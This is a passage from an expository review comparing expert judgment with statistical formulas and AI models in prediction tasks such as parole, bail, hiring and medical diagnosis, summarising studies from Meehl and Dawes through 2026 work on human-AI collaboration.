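People are fairly good at these tasks. Replacing them with a statistical copy of their own judgments would raise achievement by 0.09 on average, and using the right weights would add another 0.15. Average unmodelled knowledge (*C*) was close to zero, but this probably understates it, because Karelaia and Hogarth assumed zero where a paper gave no value, and about four fifths of the tasks were laboratory exercises, many with only two or three cues and nothing else for a judge to discover. The average was 0.17 for tasks with expert judges and 0.03 for those with novices, so experts do seem to know some things that a weighted sum leaves out. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*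 adds that earlier such reviews failed to correct properly for measurement error and other features of study design, which may have biased their estimates.

The pooled results also suggest why experience helps so little. After allowing for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but weighted the cues no better and were no more accurate overall. They found no evidence that people improved from being told the outcome after each judgment, but people did improve when told how the cues related to the outcome. A single outcome gives very little evidence about which of several facts was responsible for it, so a counsellor can watch students succeed and fail for years without learning how much weight to give an aptitude score.

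### Equal weights and random weights

The success of Goldberg's copies could mean that experts have good weights and apply them badly. Robyn Dawes tested this by comparing the copies with formulas whose weights contained no expertise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes five studies that he and Bernard Corrigan had reanalysed. They put each study's facts on a common scale and made each fact count in the sensible direction, so that higher test scores, for example, always raised the prediction. They then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times per study, and also tried giving every fact the same weight.

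The figures are correlations with the true outcome. The regression column shows how well weights fitted to one part of the data predicted the outcome in the rest.

| Task | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotic or neurotic (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
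| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The random weights predicted, on average, about as well as the copies or better in four of the five studies, and equal weights beat the copies in all five. So the copies' success is poor evidence that experts know how much each fact matters. It mostly reflects the experts' knowledge of which facts matter and in which direction, and the formula's consistency. The faculty ratings row provides the weakest evidence, because the 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students.

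Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to rank people in nearly the same order. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated facts on the same scale, a formula that counts *X* double and one that counts *Y* double still make predictions that correlate at 0.80. If the two facts correlate at 0.5, as school grades and test scores might, the predictions correlate at 0.93. Psychologists call this a flat maximum because quite large changes to the best weights barely affect accuracy.

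The sum of several weak facts can also predict an outcome better than any one of them. Suppose three facts each correlate with the outcome at 0.3 and with one another at 0.2. Their plain sum, which doesn't require anyone to estimate weights, correlates with the outcome at 0.9/√4.2, or 0.44.

Estimating weights is worthwhile only with enough data, which Dawes puts at 15 to 20 past cases for each fact in the formula. The results in his table fit this well. The MMPI study had 861 patients and 11 scores, about 78 patients per score, and regression clearly beat equal weights. The studies of grades had 90 students and 10 facts, and equal weights did slightly better. The study of faculty ratings used half its sample to estimate the weights, about 18 students per fact, and equal weights did comfortably better. A small clinic or a single employer may therefore do better with a plain count than with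 a fitted model. The facts still need to be on a common scale, however. If an admissions office adds a test score of 680 to a grade average of 3.7, the grades have practically no effect. This may be one reason plain sums of raw scores did relatively poorly in Grove and Meehl's review.

Weighted sums can work well even when facts interact. In the ellipse study, experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, shape and greyness in pairs and adding the results, so the effect of each feature depended on the others. A sum with equal weights still correlated with the true value at 0.97, because more of any feature always meant a higher value. A weighted sum can go badly wrong when the same fact is a good sign in some cases and a bad sign in others. For example, a long gap in employment is a bad sign for most applicants but a good one for those who spent it at university.

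Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of copies, and it shows how much their performance depends on preparing the data. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time, and their copies were right 72% of the time. Goldberg noticed that a few extreme values were distorting several of the ratios. After he rescaled them, 72% of the copies did better than the officers they imitated. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, although that figure is inflated if Dawes picked the best of the five ratios after seeing the results.

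*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) reports how much harm inconsistency does in hiring. Yu and Kuncel used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and motivation, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared the overall ratings with two kinds of random formula. One used the same random weights for every candidate, and the other drew new random weights for each candidate. They ran each kind 10,000 times and correlated the results with supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

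| Method | Company A | Company B, 1980s | Company B, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Plain sum of the seven ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate beat the psychologists in 77% of the runs at Company A and in every run for both Company B samples. At Company B, the psychologists did about as well as weights that changed at random for each candidate. Individual psychologists may still have been consistent, because each sample pools the work of 23 to 30 of them. If some were strict and others lenient, the pooled ratings would look inconsistent even if each psychologist was perfectly steady. Either problem would hurt an employer comparing candidates assessed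 by different psychologists, but training individual psychologists to be steadier wouldn't resolve disagreements between them.

In these studies, people still supplied nearly everything except the arithmetic. The psychologists rated the candidates' leadership, and the loan officers asked for the five ratios. Dawes and Corrigan wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to ..." and experts seem to be good at knowing which variables to look at.

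### When outcomes are hard to predict

The lens equation also limits how accurate formulas can be. Without unmodelled knowledge, every method's accuracy is a fraction of *R*e, so when the facts predict the outcome poorly, even the best formula is inaccurate and its lead over the expert is small. In the worked example, the best formula led the expert by 0.26. If *R*e fell from 0.60 to 0.22, that lead would shrink to about 0.10.

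A more complex model might find patterns that a weighted sum misses. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) tested this with the Fragile Families Challenge. The challenge used data from a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000, with interviews, home visits and psychological tests. Research teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the period up to the child's ninth birthday. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for other families.

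The organisers scored 160 teams by squared error on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. They reported the results as R², where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For a well-calibrated forecast, those figures correspond to correlations of about 0.45 and 0.22.

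A regression with four variables was only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others. An expert in the field had picked the variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The teams all tended to miss the same families, generally those with unusual outcomes. This is good evidence that the choice of method didn't limit the accuracy of the predictions. However, as Salganik and colleagues say, the evidence covers six outcomes in one study, and other data or a shorter time gap might allow better predictions.

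A successor study, *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), had more mixed results. The organisers asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some entries used a survey, and others used government records on millions of people. The organisers scored all entries with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of actual births that a model predicted with the share of its predicted births that happened.

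With government records, the best model combined decision trees, an established method, and reached 0.59. That was three times the score of a regression with a few demographic facts, so a complex model was clearly useful here. A fine-tuned large language model and a transformer trained on people's life histories both reached 0.57. With the survey, the best model reached 0.76, but a model that used only people's stated plans for having children reached 0.64, and most entries failed to beat it. Asking people about their plans improved prediction more than having millions of records without that question. The two datasets' scores aren't directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample, but the survey model also did better when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people.

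Chance explains only some of the remaining error. Sivak and colleagues simulated the randomness of conception and pregnancy and estimated that a perfect model could reach an F1 between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the data and on how many births result from failed contraception. The best models scored well below that. A low score in a contest like this doesn't prove that the outcome is unpredictable, because information that nobody recorded could still improve the predictions.

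### Whether averages decide the contest in advance

Recht accepts the evidence that formulas predict better than experts but objects to what people conclude from it. He argues that once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average success, the best procedure is necessarily a statistical one. He calls this "metrical determinism" and describes the contest between experts and formulas as rigged. On this view, the century of studies mostly confirms a result that already followed from the scoring method.

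The dispute is older than Meehl's book. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Each has his own reasons for reoffending or not, and Allport thought someone who knew them all could predict what he would do. Ten years later the epidemiologist Bradford Hill gave a strong reply to this argument, which was that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be as useless as statistics.

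Meehl illustrated a genuine exception with Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. An observer who knows that Glotz has just broken his leg should ignore the 90%. When experts claimed to spot such exceptions, Meehl again proposed counting how often they were right. The interviewer who split the 20 parolees into two halves was claiming exceptions of this kind, and his score showed whether those claims were accurate.

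Recht's argument is correct when the expert and the formula have exactly the same facts. In most of the studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed, though, the experts had more facts, so the arithmetic alone doesn't determine who wins. An expert who made good use of an interview could have beaten the formula under the same average scoring, but few did. The rules of the contest therefore explain less of the formulas' success than the word "rigged" suggests.

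The objection is stronger against the choice of what to score. A parole board may want to release a dying man to his family even though his predicted risk is the same as another prisoner's, but a measure of predictive accuracy doesn't count mercy as a benefit. Recht notes that doctors and judges often consider such benefits. Meehl's reply doesn't address them, because it concerns only whether the expert predicts better.

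Meehl's check is also much easier for dramatic exceptions than for mild ones. Suppose a board releases 630 prisoners a year, and its interviewers claim an exception for 1% of them, or about six men. The formula gives these men a 55% risk of failure. If the interviewers put the risk at 20%, about 15 cases, or two to three years' worth, would usually be enough to tell which estimate is right. If they put it at 45%, the board would need about 200 cases, or about 30 years' worth.

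## Where experts hold their own, and how newer AI compares

Experts who overrule a formula often cite Meehl's example of Professor Glotz, who usually has a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday but won't go with a broken leg. Grove and Meehl accept that such facts can matter more than their rarity suggests. Each kind of obstacle is rare, but there are so many kinds that a sizable group of people may face one on any given Friday.

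An observer can trust this exception because anyone can see the cast on Glotz's leg, and everyone knows that a man in a hip cast stays at home. But a parole interviewer who believes that a prisoner has reformed may be wrong, and even if he is right, he doesn't know how much the change lowers the risk of a new offence.

### Counting good and bad exceptions

Suppose a formula predicts that each of 1,000 men will go to the cinema, and 900 of them do. Of the 100 who stay at home, 20 have an obstacle as decisive as a broken leg. An observer spots 15 of those 20. He also mistakenly sees an obstacle in 20 of the other 980 men, 18 of whom go to the cinema.

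The observer overruled the formula 35 times. He was right 17 times, twice by luck, and wrong 18 times. The formula alone was right for 900 men, and his corrections reduced that to 899. He caught three quarters of the real obstacles and misjudged only about 2% of the other men, but the other men were so numerous that his false alarms cancelled out his successes.

If he had spoken up only when he saw a plaster cast, he might have caught 10 of the real obstacles with no false alarms, and the total would have risen to 910. Grove and Meehl suggest that experts set a high threshold for overruling a formula. The threshold should be higher when the formula gives its forecast a higher probability. A sign justifies reversing a 90% forecast only if it is more than nine times as common among the men who stay at home as among those who go. For a parolee with a 55% risk of failure, a sign of success need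 only be about 1.2 times as common among those who succeed as among those who fail. Weak evidence can therefore justify overruling the formula in a close case, as long as the interviewer is right that it is evidence.

Correct exceptions must also be common enough to noticeably improve overall accuracy. An observer who caught all 20 obstacles and raised no false alarms would improve accuracy from 90% to 92%. Grove and colleagues would have scored that as a tie, so their results don't rule out that some experts are very good at spotting rare exceptions.

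Grove and Meehl nevertheless argue that experts' exceptions are wrong more often than right. When an expert and a formula make the same yes-or-no prediction, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from their disagreements. Experts are rarely more accurate overall, so when they disagree with the formula, they must usually be wrong. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts every disagreement, including many that don't involve broken legs. Often the expert has just weighed the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that such errors could hide a smaller number of good exceptions, in which case forbidding exceptions would make the experts even less accurate. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated these errors from the good exceptions.

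Dawes and colleagues describe a small test of apparent exceptions at the University of Oregon. The psychology department found that a cut-off based on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants its admissions committee rejected and none of those the committee accepted. The following year, Dawes told the committee that it would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he secretly added any applicant below it who seemed to have a special strength. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have any chance of admission, because there was always someone above the cut-off with a comparable strength. An applicant who looks special when a reader considers one file alone can look much less special beside the others. The test measured only the committee's opinions, so it didn't show how the rejected applicants would have done as students.

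Doctors have better grounds for departing from a formula when they have examined the patient. Dawes and colleagues mention two studies from 1989 in which doctors beat a formula. In one, an intensive care doctor who had taken each patient's history and done a physical examination made better predictions than APACHE-II, a score for the severity of illness. In the other, doctors who saw the patients made better diagnoses than a formula did. Dawes and colleagues suspect that the doctors noticed useful signs that the formulas didn't include. By 1991 a new version, APACHE-III, was predicting survival to discharge better than doctors did. This fits that explanation, although the improvement may have had other causes.

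### What experts need in order to learn

Some experts learn to recognise signs that nobody has written down. In one neonatal intensive care unit, nurses could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular infants and worked out which signs they were using. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

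In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein give an example from Kahneman's own experience. Klein had spent much of his career studying skilled professionals such as fire commanders, while Kahneman was known for experiments on errors of judgment. As a young man, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt as certain as before about each new candidate.

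The two men mostly agreed about expert intuition, though they had expected not to. They concluded that skilled intuition develops under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions have been met, as Kahneman's experience in the army illustrates.

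Chess meets both conditions. The whole position is visible on the board, and a player often finds out within a few moves that a move was bad. Strong players need about ten years to build a store of patterns, which one estimate puts at 50,000 to 100,000. Even so, computers have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s. The conditions therefore help predict when people will become skilled, but meeting them doesn't imply that people will do better than a machine.

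Weather forecasters also learn quickly whether they were right. They are better at routine forecasts of temperature and rainfall than at forecasting hail, probably because they get less practice with it. Kahneman and Klein think such unevenness is normal in professional work. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable and poor at noticing signs of fraud, and neither the auditor nor the client can easily tell where the auditor's skill ends.

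Parole interviewing meets neither condition well. The cues are weak, as the modest results of the Pennsylvania formula showed. An interviewer may hear about a parolee's failure months later, or never, and can't find out how the prisoners he turned down would have behaved. Kahneman and Klein don't discuss parole, but they cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists court judges, clinical psychologists and admissions officers among the professionals who perform poorly despite their experience. The review lists livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts among those who perform well. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* that feedback in hiring, too, is often absent, late or incomplete.

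Faster feedback alone might not help the interviewers much, because people learn little from a single outcome when the cues are weak, as Karelaia and Hogarth's results suggested. A chess player who loses a queen to an obvious threat, however, can learn from that one game.

Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to do better than people where cues are weak, because formulas can detect faint regularities and apply them consistently. They also expect machines to do better where the situation is almost perfectly regular and people fail only through lapses of attention, as with automatic trains in airports. Experts therefore have their best chance between these extremes, in work such as nursing and firefighting.

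This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence against parole interviewers. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues. Colleagues' judgments can show that one fire commander is better than another, but not that either would beat a formula. It can also be hard to know in advance whether the cues in a field are regular. Philip Tetlock followed experts' long-term political forecasts for about 15 years before it was clear that they were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

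### Lay people against a court risk score

Feedback mattered in a dispute over COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Courts had used it to assess more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that online survey respondents with little or no criminal justice expertise were as accurate as COMPAS at predicting which defendants would reoffend.

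Dressel and Farid also built a formula from two facts, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was almost as accurate as COMPAS, which used 137. The study weakens the case for complicated risk scores much more than it weakens Burgess and Meehl's case for formulas, because they never claimed that a good formula had to be complicated.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. The algorithms also beat the people on all three of the other datasets they tried. They also changed features of the original design that didn't resemble how courts work.

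The most important change Lin and colleagues made was to withhold feedback. People in the original experiment learned after each prediction whether they had been right, but judges don't get an answer after each defendant. Without feedback, the algorithms' lead grew. The original participants also saw only a few facts about each defendant, while court files often contain many more. Lin and colleagues gave some participants a fuller set of risk factors from the LSI-R, a longer assessment used in prisons and probation, and the algorithms did better than people with this fuller information.

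Lin and colleagues also varied the base rate of rearrest, which may help explain why feedback is so useful. Suppose 10 of 100 defendants will be rearrested, but a participant expects half to be and so predicts 50 rearrests. At least 40 of those predictions must be wrong, even if the participant ranks the defendants perfectly. Someone who sees the outcome after each case will soon notice that rearrests are rare and predict fewer of them. Feedback would then mainly correct their estimate of the overall rate, without making them any better at judging which defendants are more likely to be rearrested.

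Together the two studies suggest that ordinary people can combine a few facts about as well as a risk score when they are repeatedly told the correct answers, but do worse than the score in conditions closer to those of a court. Neither study directly tested judges, who have more experience and see the defendant in person. The participants had only written facts, so they could not notice a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the file left out.

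### Images and free text as recorded facts

An expert's private information is whatever the formula can't use. For most of the history of these comparisons, that included nearly everything in a photograph or a page of notes. Recht recalls that in 1986 Meehl still described machines as barely able to recognise printed characters. Ten years later, Grove and Meehl explained how to put a social worker's narrative into a formula: a researcher would list the words that mean "aggressive", and a clerk would count how often they appeared. Grove and Meehl admitted that this lost some of the narrative's flavour. They also imagined a computer that analysed a patient's speech from moment to moment during therapy, which they called a "science fiction idea" that would be foolish to dismiss.

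Image models removed much of the need for experts to code images by hand before a formula could use them. In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, pathologists first had to rate nine features of each slide. Developers can now train a neural network on the slides themselves, and the network may pick up patterns that no pathologist thought to rate.

Language models have done something similar for written notes. If a nurse writes that a patient's leg is in plaster, a points score with no item for broken legs can't use the note, but a language model that processes the whole record can. Experts now have an advantage only when they know facts that nobody has recorded, such as how a patient looked when he stood up.

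Language models, though, may not match the record of the older formulas, which owed much of their success to consistency. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a doctor who submits the same file twice may get two different diagnoses, unless the operator turns the randomness off. Many of these models have also learned mostly from general text, not from counts of what happened to similar patients. When such a model gives a 30% risk, the figure may not be based on any group of past patients of whom 30% had the outcome. Researchers have to test afresh whether the model is accurate.

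### Comparisons with doctors

*Meta-Analysis on Comparison of Diagnostic Accuracy Between Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare Professionals* (2026) pools such tests and covers 32 studies published between 2015 and August 2025. The largest group, 13 studies, came from radiology, and four studies were about burnout among clinicians. The odds ratio in the table is the AI's odds of a correct diagnosis divided by the doctors' odds, so a figure above 1 favours the AI.

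| Comparison group | AI correct | Doctors correct | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors still training in a specialty | 95% | 82% | 3.34 (1.13 to 9.86) |
| General doctors, such as those in primary care | 81% | 71% | 1.51 (1.17 to 1.96) |
| Specialists | 91% | 86% | 0.72 (0.25 to 2.07) |

The AI systems did better than trainees and general doctors. The comparison with specialists is unclear because the percentages favour the AI while the odds ratio favours the specialists, probably because the odds ratio gives more weight to the more precise studies. The review concludes that AI and specialists have similar accuracy, but the interval is too wide to establish that. If specialists are right 86% of the time, the interval is consistent with the AI being right anywhere from 61% to 93% of the time.

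These averages also combine very different systems, including image models built for a single task, symptom-checking apps, and language models as old as GPT-3, released in 2020. The best language models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3, so the averages probably understate what current models can do with text.

In most of the studies, the AI and the doctors judged the same images or clinical cases. This meets Meehl's condition that both sides have the same facts, but doctors normally have more. A radiologist in such a study usually can't ask the patient where it hurts or call the doctor who ordered the scan. An AI's win over doctors on images alone is therefore weaker evidence of how the two would compare in a clinic than the older studies in which statistical aids beat experts who had extra facts.

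A few studies used vignettes, short written descriptions of patients. The writer of a vignette has already chosen which facts to mention, a part of the doctor's work that experts seem to be especially good at. If the cases come from published reports, a language model's training data may also have included the report and its answer.

The choice of cases can even determine whether an AI or a doctor performs better. Suppose the AI detects 95% of patients with a disease and correctly clears 85% of those without it, while the doctor detects 80% and clears 95%.

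| Share of cases with the disease | AI correct | Doctor correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.25% |

A researcher who collects equal numbers of sick and healthy cases would find the AI more accurate. But in a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, the doctor would be right more often. A hospital might still prefer the AI if missing the disease is much worse than a false alarm.

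Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues note in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (2026) that the "correct" diagnosis in medical data often rests on expert opinion, sometimes that of one person, and that specialists frequently disagree. In a comparison with AI, a doctor who correctly sees something those experts missed is therefore marked wrong. If the same experts also labelled the AI's training data, the AI has been trained to agree with them. Cabitza and colleagues add that researchers have tested very few medical models on new patients as they arrive. Most comparisons with doctors use old cases, so it is uncertain how well the models would do on future patients.

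Individual studies from 2026 mostly report that language models come close to doctors. More than 60 journal articles have cited *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review, and several of them are new comparisons. Ferreira Santos and colleagues used vignettes and found that language models approached clinicians' performance in sorting patients by cardiovascular risk. Li found that four models approached specialists' accuracy in diagnosing dental pain. Hack and colleagues found AI and clinicians comparable at prognosis, using written accounts of patients taking biologic drugs for nasal polyps. These tasks are narrow, and a model that approaches a specialist's performance still does slightly worse than the specialist.

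On this evidence, a hospital has good reason to expect a well-tested image model to outperform a trainee on the task it was built for, but much less reason to expect it to outperform an experienced specialist who can examine the patient.

### Questions with no agreed answer

Some work is left out of these comparisons because nobody agrees on what counts as a right answer. Kahneman and Klein say an algorithm needs a reliable, measurable outcome and a body of similar past cases. A fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding has a clear enough outcome, but there are almost no similar cases from which a fire commander could have learned or a formula could have been built.

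More often there are plenty of cases but no agreement on which outcome to predict. Meijer and colleagues tell employers to start by deciding what they want to predict, such as how well someone will do the job or whether they will be a friendly colleague. An employer who wants both has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and can't work that out from the records of past employees. Similarly, a hospital can check a forecast that a patient will live for six months, but it has no comparable way to check whether the patient was right to spend those months at home rather than in hospital.

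Grove and Meehl partly answer this by arguing that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will make a good outcome more likely. Open-ended questions therefore often contain smaller ones whose answers researchers can score. If an interviewer suggests that a prisoner should live with his brother after release, a formula can estimate his chance of keeping a job there, given enough similar cases. But someone has to think of that arrangement first, and a language model can now make such suggestions too. To find out whether its suggestions are better than the interviewer's, researchers would have to try both on many prisoners or ask a panel which it preferred, and the panel's preferences might have little to do with how the prisoners fared.

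## Whether better predictions lead to better decisions

A parole board that switches to a more accurate score may not get better results. People may ignore the score when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. Even if they use it well, the action it prompts, such as closer supervision, may not help. Most comparisons of experts with formulas don't address either problem, because they measure only how accurate the predictions are.

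### People and models deciding together

In most workplaces a person sees the model's answer and makes the final decision, in the hope that the pair will do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. On average, the pairs beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which puts the average pair ahead of about 74% of unaided people. But the pairs did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

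An experiment with fake hotel reviews helps explain how both results can be true. People alone correctly told real reviews from fake ones 55% of the time, the AI 73% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer 69% of the time. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, then out of 100 reviews, both are right about 40 times and both are wrong about 12 times. They disagree on the other 48, where the AI is right about 33 times and the person about 15. To get 69 reviews right, the pair must choose the right answer in about 29 of those disagreements. That is more than the 15 the person would get right alone, but fewer than the 33 the pair would get right by always accepting the AI's answer.

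The same researchers also ran the experiment with pictures of birds, which people were better at classifying. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. On the same assumption about mistakes, exactly one of the two would be right on about 36 of every 100 pictures, and the pair must have chosen the right answer on about 31 of those.

Across the experiments, adding the AI improved people's results by an average of 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding a person worsened the AI's results by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident it was, made no significant difference. The participants ranged from doctors to online workers and the results varied widely,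 so the averages are a weak guide to any one workplace. But if the pattern holds, a person with the final say will more often make results worse as models improve.

Evidence on doctors who use language models is still thin. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to June 2025, too early to include the models of late 2026, and found ten that met their criteria. In the two that measured diagnostic accuracy, doctors with a model were right 1.59 times as often as doctors without one, but the 95% interval, 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether the model helped or hurt. Two studies that scored diagnosis and treatment together found a gain of about five percentage points, but a new study could plausibly find anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Doctors with a model wrote better notes, but factual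 error rates of about 26% to 36% undercut that benefit. In studies that also tested the model alone, doctors using the model did not always do better than the model by itself.

### Trusting a model too much or too little

Overreliance means following a model when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms, each shown with a suggested grade that the researchers had prepared but attributed to an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

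Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake. In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast how well MBA students had done, using information from their applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and the actual results. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it had been more accurate than the human forecasters. They had seen it make mistakes, and they seem to have forgiven human mistakes more easily. A user with this attitude may abandon a model after it makes an error, even when the alternative is worse, instead of reporting the error so that someone can fix it.

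Most people in laboratory studies of crime prediction rely too little on an algorithm's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites one experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In another, people with advice were more accurate than people without it, but still clearly less accurate than the algorithm.

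The form of the advice also affects decisions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that in Kentucky, adding a bail recommendation to the algorithm's risk predictions changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. The recommendation gave the judges no new information about the defendant, but it may have made them feel safer from blame if the decision went wrong.

### Judges who override bail recommendations

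The most detailed evidence on overrides in real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain the defendant, and facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

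Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Comparing misconduct rates alone would have been unfair to lenient judges, because a strict judge can keep misconduct low by releasing only the safest defendants.

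Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. Angelova and colleagues plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges and extended the line to a judge who releases everyone. The estimates depend on that line being roughly right, though several other ways of drawing it gave similar results.

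At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants at random. The lottery figure is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 97%.

The remaining 10%, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm. More and less skilled judges overrode it about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so the difference seems to come from how they used facts the algorithm left out. In a survey, the more skilled judges put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled put more weight on demographic facts such as race. Less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant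 arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group.

These differences weren't just luck, since judges who did better in the earlier half of their cases also tended to do better in the later half. Angelova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the two halves after allowing for statistical noise. However, the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the six reliably, so a court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would have trouble choosing them.

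A judge may also have good reasons to override a recommendation even if she predicts no better than the tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses early data from the first randomised trial of giving judges a widely used pretrial score, the Public Safety Assessment. The results suggest that its recommendations may be harsher than necessary. A judge who releases more people than such a tool recommends may therefore make better decisions, even if she ranks defendants no better. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in how many people were released by comparing judges with the algorithm at equal release rates. To check whether the judges were concentrating on the most serious misconduct, they also weighted each type by its cost to society, and 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm.

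Public pressure didn't improve the judges' use of the algorithm either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual habits soon after the vote, and misconduct rates barely changed.

### When a veto is a safeguard

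Giving a human a veto over a model helps correct its errors only if the human is better than chance at spotting them. People who worry about a model's errors often want such a veto, and *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two sensible reasons for one: the data may contain mistakes, and a case may have unusual features.

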